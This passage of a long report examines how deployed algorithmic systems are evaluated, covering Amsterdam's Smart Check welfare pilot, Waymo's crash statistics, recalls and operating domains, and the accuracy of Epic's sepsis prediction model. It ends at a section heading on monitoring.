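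Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city's government, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with such bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final end to autumn 2024.

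### Who paid for the test

The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing staff did much of the work. If the projected savings had been real, the model would have paid for itself in about three months, so the attempt was financially reasonable. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. The council had no vote on the pilot and learned of it only in the month it was due to start.

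Applicants bore a different cost. The earlier trial could not hurt them, but in the pilot a wrong flag could lead to a real investigation. Patients who tried Google's AMIE chatbot in Boston had volunteered and received payment, and a doctor watched every conversation. People who applied for welfare in Amsterdam that summer needed the money and had nowhere else to apply, and the city ran all incoming applications through the model. (The EU AI Act now has its own rules on testing in real conditions.)

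Whether the pilot was justified depends partly on whether the city could have learned the same things without it. Much of what went wrong would probably have appeared in a silent run, in which the corrected model scored new applications while caseworkers kept making the decisions. Staff could have re-examined a sample of flagged and unflagged files without consequences, as they had done with flagged files in the trial. This would have taken more staff time, but it would have revealed the excess of flags and given the city the comparison with caseworkers that it lacked. The city should therefore have started with a silent run. It could then have used a smaller pilot to study how officers respond to the model's flags when their decisions count, which only a live pilot can show.

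### Two readings of the failure

Lighthouse Reports presents Smart Check as a hard test for responsible AI, the practices meant to make AI systems fair and accountable. The city had consulted academics, its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte. It had also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. De Zwart says the city used every tool available and still went ahead with "fundamentally a bad idea".

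But the city prepared less thoroughly on statistics than on ethics. The training set had seven times the caseworkers' flagging rate, which is a well-known hazard, and the city could have worked out in advance how this would affect the number of wrong flags. The Participation Council came closer to the problem than the experts who approved the project. In its letter of March 2022, it argued that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because there was so little fraud to find, and asked the city to stop. The failure is weak evidence that careful preparation cannot work, because one of the most important calculations seems not to have affected the plan.

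The more favourable reading is that the staged approach worked as intended. The city decided in advance to test whether the model was fair and whether it worked, and ended the project when the model failed both tests. Audits of hiring tools usually check for bias but not for whether the tool works. About 1,600 people had gone through Amsterdam's system when the project ended, whereas the childcare scandal lasted six years. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, thinks that progress in this field requires trial and error.

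This reading is the more convincing of the two, although a silent run could have stopped the model sooner and without harming anyone. The pilot also worked only because someone was willing to act on bad results. OpenAI fared worse with GPT-4o, when its A/B test looked good and managers discounted the testers who were uneasy.

Neither reading matters much to some critics, because they object to the system's purpose. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk profiling by governments and asked public bodies to stop using it immediately, as van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International*, an article for a Dutch magazine on public administration. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) suggests separating this objection from the statistical one by imagining the same system without any disparity and asking whether it would then be just. If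 Smart Check had spread its wrong flags evenly across groups, the city would still have investigated more people for little gain. Narayanan accepts fairness measures for diagnosing problems in the whole decision process, but not as targets for a model to meet.

The city has not given up on algorithms in general. In October 2023, weeks before Groot Wassink announced his decision to stop Smart Check, its executive told the local audit office that banning algorithms was undesirable and that well-designed ones could be more objective than staff. In the letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive also promised that high-risk algorithms would come to it for approval. But Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

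### Back to the caseworkers

Ending the pilot returned the screening to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, lists the protections in the human process: a second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on prejudice, and nobody records an applicant's religion or origin. These protections do not measure how often caseworkers are wrong about each group.

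According to the letter, the department received 116 complaints in 2023 about how staff treated people, and only four complaints since 2020 had used the word "discrimination" in their description. Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of bias, because a woman under investigation cannot know that a man with the same papers would not have been investigated. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

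The people being screened had little influence on whether the project went ahead. Their Participation Council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but could not persuade it to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, which is true but leaves out the council's main conclusion. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch cities, argues that citizens' experience has to be part of evaluation as well as design. In Amsterdam, that might have meant asking applicants whom the model wrongly flagged how the investigation had affected them.

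Outsiders could learn about Smart Check because Amsterdam was unusually open about it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions in a public employment system, reports that comparatively few deployed public-sector systems have been independently evaluated. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for eight demographic characteristics. Other governments could copy this arrangement, although it required trust and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The public register is less informative. Its entry for Smart Check, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists as advantages that it treats groups more equally than the old process and judges applications better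 than staff.

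## Automated driving: a defined operating domain and counts of real crashes

Amsterdam had only about 1,600 applications to judge its welfare model by. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in US cities, has far more evidence. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its published safety data. Driving is also a narrower task than answering any question a user types. Regulators approve automated cars for specific roads and conditions, and a crash is easier to recognise than bad advice.

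### Where a car may drive

In California, the operational design domain is part of a car's permit. Before a company can offer automated cars to the public, it must tell the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) their domain and which common conditions they cannot handle. It must also certify that it has tested the cars and is satisfied that they are safe. California DMV (2023) lists these requirements in its announcement of a permit for Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that drives on highways at up to 40 miles per hour.

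The table compares the operating domains of Drive Pilot and Waymo. It draws on the California DMV's list of permits and, for Waymo, on a separate DMV page from before the state restricted the company in November 2026.

| Condition | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Highways around four urban areas, plus two interstate routes | Roads in a long list of approved cities |
| Time | Daytime | All hours |
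| Weather | No heavy fog, smoke or dust, no snowstorms, no flooding | All rain, fog and other conditions |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph | All speeds |
| On leaving the domain | The driver takes over when prompted | The car brings itself to a safe stop |

The last row reflects a difference in design. Drive Pilot is a Level 3 system on the car industry's scale of automation, so a driver must stay behind the wheel. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and often have nobody on board who could take over.

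Software can easily enforce some limits of an operating domain, for example by rejecting a destination outside the map or checking the time of day. Other limits depend on the car detecting a change in conditions. Drive Pilot's 2023 permit excludes construction zones and heavy rain, but these exclusions protect people only if the car detects such conditions in time to hand over control.

When something goes wrong, a company can also narrow the domain, which reduces exposure to the hazard at once, while engineers are still working on the software. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads. Before it had a permanent fix, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

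### From the domain to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, describes what the argument should cover. It prescribes no particular tests and sets no passing score, so the developer chooses the evidence and an assessor judges whether it supports the claims. For an automated car, the argument runs roughly as follows:

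1. The main claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk within its domain.
2. The developer lists the hazards that the domain contains, such as pedestrians at night, emergency vehicles or a failed sensor.
3. For each hazard, the developer sets a criterion for acceptable performance and supplies evidence from analysis, simulation, test tracks or roads.
4. The developer states the assumptions behind the evidence and checks after release whether they still hold.

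The operating domain determines how much the developer has to prove. Mercedes-Benz needs no evidence about cyclists on city streets, because Drive Pilot is not permitted to drive there. But the developer also needs evidence that each exclusion works. If it excludes heavy fog, it has to show that the car can detect heavy fog and that a driver who has been reading email can take over safely. Waymo's approved domain excludes very little, so its safety case has to cover almost everything that happens on a Californian road.

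Waymo says it breaks down possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence before it deploys a system. It describes its crash statistics as a later check on this process. The statistics are needed because a well-argued safety case can still omit a hazard nobody thought of.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Suppose that a fleet has driven m miles without a fatal crash, and that fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none is:

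e^(−r × m)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make such a clean record even less likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives r × m = ln 20, which is about 3, so:

upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 / miles driven

US driving results in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the figure commonly used for this calculation. To bring the upper bound down to that rate, the fleet must drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if one death occurs and about 578 million if two occur.

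Even a safe car could easily fail this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A car as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of passing, one with half the human death rate a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of that rate a 74% chance.

It takes far fewer miles to compare automated vehicles with human drivers on more common events. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 1.61 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles, so an automated system would need about 1.9 million miles without one to show that it matches them. For crashes that cause a serious injury or death, which occur at 0.21 per million miles, it would need about 14 million. Researchers therefore learn about injuries long before they learn about deaths, and have to assume that the two are related.

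California requires much less driving than any of this. Under regulations adopted in 2026, a company must log 50,000 test miles with ordinary-sized vehicles before moving to the next permit phase, according to the trade magazine CCJ's article *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Even if those miles pass without an airbag crash, the upper bound on the rate of such crashes is 60 per million miles, about 37 times the human rate. The requirement can expose a very bad system, but the regulator has to rely on the developer's other evidence to assess anything better.

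The calculation also assumes that all the miles are alike, and a software update weakens that assumption. Strictly, the count should start again with each release. If a fleet drove 5 million miles a week and received new software every nine weeks, each release would drive 45 million miles. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on a release's death rate would still be 6.7 per 100 million miles, six times the human rate, when the next release replaced it.

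Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It explains that smaller groups would give less certain results, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable if most updates are small improvements, but it can hide a bad update. If a single release had driven 45 million of Waymo's miles with twice the usual rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction in such crashes would have been 79% rather than 82%.

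Waymo could publish injury rates for each software release. At its usual rate, 45 million miles would produce about 30 injury crashes, enough to detect a doubling of the rate. The company relies on its own approval process for new software, whereas medical regulators have begun to review some planned changes in advance.

### Disengagements, crash reports and crashes per mile

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often treat data collected for monitoring or legal compliance as if it were designed to compare systems. They examine three kinds of data on automated cars.

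| Data | What it records | What it can support | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement reports | Test miles, and the times when automated driving ended because of a fault or a safety concern | A view of one company's testing | Which company's cars are safer |
| Federal crash reports | Individual crashes of cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Detection of problems that need investigation | Crash risk, since the reports do not say how far the cars drove |
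| Crash rates compared with a human benchmark | Crashes and miles for one fleet and for human drivers | A comparison on matched roads | Safety outside those roads and conditions |

Lin and colleagues group the ways of misreading such data into four mismatches. The first is a construct mismatch, in which the event being counted is not the quality people care about. A disengagement may mean that the car was about to hit someone, or that a careful test driver took over early. A company could improve its disengagement figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

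An exposure mismatch arises when people compare counts of an event without accounting for how many opportunities it had to occur. This mistake is easy to make with the federal crash reports because a company that doubles its fleet will probably report more crashes even if its cars have become safer.

A domain mismatch occurs when someone uses a result from one set of conditions to support a claim about another. One company may test on quiet suburban roads and another in the centre of San Francisco, so their results may not be comparable. California's disengagement reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. The state has since changed its reporting rules, so even one company's figures may not be comparable over time.

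The last is a capture mismatch, in which differences in how people record events look like differences in performance. Automated cars have sensors that register every scrape, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the collisions Waymo reported changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph. Federal reports can also be incomplete, unverified or duplicated.

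The paper's remedy is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before data can support a comparison. The evaluator starts from the claim, then specifies the outcome that represents it, the measure of exposure, the domain, the way events enter the data, and who can see and check them. An evaluator who instead starts from the data a regulator happens to hold will tend to make whatever claim those data seem to support. The contract is a proposal that Lin and colleagues have not tried on a system.

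### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's study comes closest to meeting such a contract. It covers Phoenix, San Francisco and its surroundings, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash data come from the federal reports and include crashes that were another driver's fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
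| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and official traffic estimates. The researchers select passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice, because the denominator includes both drivers' miles. The earlier peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 56.7 million miles.

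The researchers raise the human injury rate, which favours Waymo, because about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers go unreported to police, by a federal estimate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would be about 74% lower. The main result does not depend on the adjustment, since the other two outcomes are not adjusted and show reductions at least as large.

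Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar across cities, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Differences in the benchmark are the main reason the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. An error in San Francisco's benchmark would distort the headline figure, but even if the true human rate there were half the estimate, Waymo's would be 80% lower.

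The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99% because of chance alone. Waymo counts a crash in this group only if a police report confirms the severity, and marks the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to about 90%.

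The reduction was also smaller than average for rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars had 48% fewer injury crashes of this type, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The figures combine cases in which the Waymo was hit from behind with those in which it hit the vehicle ahead.

Waymo's total is now close to the 275 million miles in the calculation above, but this does not show that its cars cause fewer deaths. The calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test fatalities separately. It offers instead a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful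 evidence for a safety case, but people caused these crashes, and software may cause different ones.

Critics could also object to the comparison with average drivers, who include drunk and distracted people in old cars. Waymo replies that its service replaces the average driver. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, applied a stricter standard by comparing Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with those for recent car models. Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

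### Who can check the figures

The most independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Its researchers first removed minor incidents, judging that only 22% of 736 crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough for a police report. Comparing the raw federal count with police statistics would therefore be misleading. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash involvement rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places.

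This reduction is smaller than Waymo's, but it is for a different outcome, which includes crashes that only damaged property. Both results show a large reduction, but they are not fully independent, because IIHS used Waymo's mileage and Waymo lists the institute among its research partners.

IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Operators have the best evidence about their own products, as OpenAI does with its stored conversations. Lin and colleagues call this a tension between access and independence. They do not think this invalidates an operator's study, but they want the operator to disclose its definitions and let others repeat the analysis.

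Waymo lets outsiders check its crash rates to an unusual degree. Anyone can download its list of crashes, match them to the federal reports and recalculate the rates using its reported mileage. Outsiders can also check serious crashes against police reports, but they have no second source for the mileage. An auditor with access to the vehicles' logs could supply one. Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for its true injury rate to match that of human drivers.

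A regulator could also require every operator to publish its mileage. Currently, a company with a poor record can avoid comparison by withholding its mileage, and Waymo's good figures apply only to its own cars.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for these buses and then drive on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the official recall notice. The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the school bus's way and should move.

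Neither the old feature nor the new predictions would have caused this alone. Waymo's pre-release checks did not block the software, and the first known case occurred on 22 September, days after most of the fleet had received it.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports. Waymo updated all its affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A letter cited 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin and asked the company not to drive while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, wrote to ask whether Waymo had complied and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed one for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

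The problem continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a later case. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This time the error came from the human check. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so human driving is far from perfect too.

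In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not yet reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

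Waymo's crash statistics do not show the fault that led to the recall, because no car hit anyone. A rate per encounter with a stopped school bus would measure the fault better than a rate per mile, because cars meet these buses only on some streets and at certain hours. If a fleet met 1,000 stopped buses in 10 million miles and passed 20 illegally, the rate would be only two per million miles, but one encounter in 50 would put children at risk.

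Citations are also a weak measure because they can depend on whether a district's school buses have cameras. The bus in the January case had cameras that record cars passing its stop arms, and in a district without them the same conduct might leave no record.

### Losing the freeways

In another 2026 recall, Waymo reported that its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. As an interim remedy, Waymo again narrowed the operating domain by reducing freeway driving, according to the NHTSA notice. It resumed freeway service later that year.

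On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

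Potter notes that Waymo had cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes in earlier disputes. Using that figure to defend freeway service would be a domain mismatch, because the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a reliable result. The ban does not undermine the results for surface streets, where Waymo's service continued.

The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. Requiring evidence about particular hazards, as in a safety case, suits the problem better than waiting for enough crashes to accumulate.

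### Systems without a boundary

Lin and colleagues expect the same questions to apply to medical systems and AI agents, but say that the contract's use in other fields needs more study. The statistics transfer easily to a general chatbot, and a popular chatbot has plenty of exposure, which is scarce for cars. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million replies, a developer needs about three million replies without a failure. ChatGPT receives that many health queries in about two hours.

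Failures are much harder to recognise with chatbots than with cars. A crash leaves damage, injuries and often a police report, while someone harmed by following a chatbot's bad medical advice may never connect the two. The unit of exposure is also uncertain. Invented facts can be counted per reply, but dependence on a chatbot develops over weeks, so it should be measured per user over time. There is also no obvious human benchmark, since the alternative to a chatbot may be a doctor, a search engine, a friend or no help at all.

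The larger obstacle is limiting the domain, because the users of a general chatbot decide what to ask, whereas a developer can keep a car out of snow by choosing the city where it operates. A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a safe stop is a refusal. Refusing works only if the model detects that a request is outside its domain, and it can do harm when someone urgently needs an answer.

A company that deploys a chatbot for one purpose can apply more of the approach used for automated driving. A bank could limit its chatbot to questions about card payments, remove its access to other accounts and have it pass other questions to staff. Customers could still type anything, but the chatbot could affect them in far fewer ways. The bank could then write a safety case for that use and count failures per payment query.

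The boundary would not make the list of hazards complete. School buses, police officers and road works were all inside Waymo's approved domain. A domain limits where a system works and what it may do, but ordinary events can still combine in new ways within those limits, and some of these combinations will appear only once the system is in service.

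## Hospital prediction models after deployment: monitoring and planned updates

When hospitals use models to predict illness, failures are harder to count than Waymo's crashes because doctors act on the predictions, which changes the outcomes that would show whether the predictions were right. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its electronic health records.

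Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs fast treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. Epic's sepsis prediction model reads the patient's record every 15 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. The software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has set.

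### The first version at Michigan

Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test. They compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

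The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that the model gives a random patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a random one who does not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

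At the researchers' alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flagged, was 33%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap in accuracy to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a doctor had acted, because by then an alert is of little use.

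Epic disputed the alert threshold and pointed to lower mortality elsewhere, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. A different threshold would have changed the numbers of missed cases and alerts, but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Lower mortality can have causes other than the model.

### What changed in version 2

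Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists three likely weaknesses of the first version: it used antibiotics as an input, its developers had compared it with non-clinical labels, and it transferred poorly between hospitals. Using antibiotics as an input is a problem because they partly reveal what the doctor already suspects.

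Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. Researchers usually identify suspected infection from a doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics.

| Evaluation | Version and set-up | Hospital visits | AUC | Share of cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
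|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | Version 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Version 2, tuned locally, live | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Version 2, trained locally, silent | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | Version 2, not tuned, silent | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

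Clinicians did not see the scores during the silent evaluations. The last row comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which also cites an earlier study of 35,076 emergency-department visits that found an AUC of 0.90.

Wong and colleagues provide the best comparison of the two versions, because both versions scored the same patients. Version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. The size of the improvement is less certain, because only version 2 triggered alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis, which would make version 2 look more accurate than it is.

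Most alerts are still false, mainly because sepsis is uncommon. Amsterdam had the same base-rate problem with welfare applications. The Michigan figures imply that version 2 would flag about 50 patients a day to catch 60% of cases, and that only about seven of them would have sepsis. The load is heavier if staff have to respond to every high score. They would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours.

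Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual accuracy calculation hides this burden. Following that method, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This requires knowing when sepsis will start, which doctors do not. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but their hospitals had tuned the model.

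Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a time. This reduces the number of alerts but can also hide useful ones. In the Tufts data, silencing for eight hours lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53, close to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alerts suppressed later alerts just before sepsis began. A hospital should therefore test its silencing rule along with the model.

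None of these evaluations measured whether the alerts saved lives. They also came late, since the first outside test of version 2 at several health systems appeared more than three years after its release. Hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence about version 1. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, covering 731 hospitals, used version 2.

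### Why results differ between hospitals

Part of the variation comes from the patients. In Wong and colleagues' study, version 2 did best where more cases began in the emergency department, and worst at the two specialist centres, where patients were sicker and stayed longer. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that an earlier study of nine hospitals found the same pattern for version 1, which did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

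Including many healthier people also makes the ranking easier. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission. The AUC was 0.89 over all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 2021 Michigan study covered admitted patients, so the rise from 0.63 to 0.89 overstates the improvement between versions.

Hospitals also differ in how quickly they produce data. Epic advises against using version 2's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A model that flags 60% of the remaining cases would flag about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Faster laboratory results could raise these figures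 without a change to the model.

The threshold does not transfer either. To catch 60% of eligible cases, Michigan would have to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory at a score of 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases.

Even in a single hospital system, a sepsis model's measured accuracy depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored a model on the same visits using three official definitions. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89. The definition behind US hospital quality reports gave 2,366 cases and a higher AUC of 0.94, but a smaller share of alerts were correct. A definition for public health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85. A vendor and a hospital can therefore report different results for the same model without either being wrong.

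Before deciding whether to use version 2, Mass General Brigham trained it on about 250,000 of its own past patient encounters and ran it silently for more than five months, whereas Amsterdam never ran its corrected welfare model silently.

### How treatment distorts the measurement

If a deployed model's alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a model therefore appears less accurate the more harm it prevents.

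Suppose 700 of 10,000 patients would develop sepsis without alerts. The model flags 2,500 patients, including 560 of the 700, so its sensitivity is 80%. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 233 cases. The hospital now records 467 cases, of which the model flagged 327. Measured sensitivity has fallen to 70%, and the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis has fallen from 22% to 13%, although the model ranks patients as well as before. A manager who saw only these figures might switch off a model that was helping patients.

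Ansari and colleagues derive a correction. For sensitivity it amounts to:

true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

In the example this is 1 − 140 / (467 + 233), or 80% again. Nobody can observe the prevented cases, so the method estimates them from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors give it after the alerts begin.

The correction recovered the true values in simulations, but it requires data on everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It also assumes that each patient gets only one prediction and that the model influences doctors only through alerts. Epic's model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so the method would need more work before a hospital could apply it to sepsis.

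A simpler solution is to withhold alerts for some patients at random and measure the model's accuracy among them. This prevents the alerts from affecting the outcomes used to measure accuracy, but it becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Hospitals can also track outcomes such as deaths, but these depend on more than the model's accuracy. Deaths may fall because winter has ended, or stay level because staff ignore an accurate model.

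Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is, because under Sepsis-3 the cultures and antibiotics they prompt can help to create a recorded case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after version 2 went live, and every site had already been using alerts from version 1. This is some reassurance, but the rate could also stay level if prevented cases and extra diagnoses offset each other.

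A model can stay accurate while it harms patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give an invented example involving patients near the end of life. A hospital uses a model to predict survival and gives radiotherapy only to patients predicted to live longer, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited don't receive it and die sooner. Their deaths match the model's predictions, and its AUC rises. Hospitals therefore have to monitor patients' outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

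### Monitoring a model step by step

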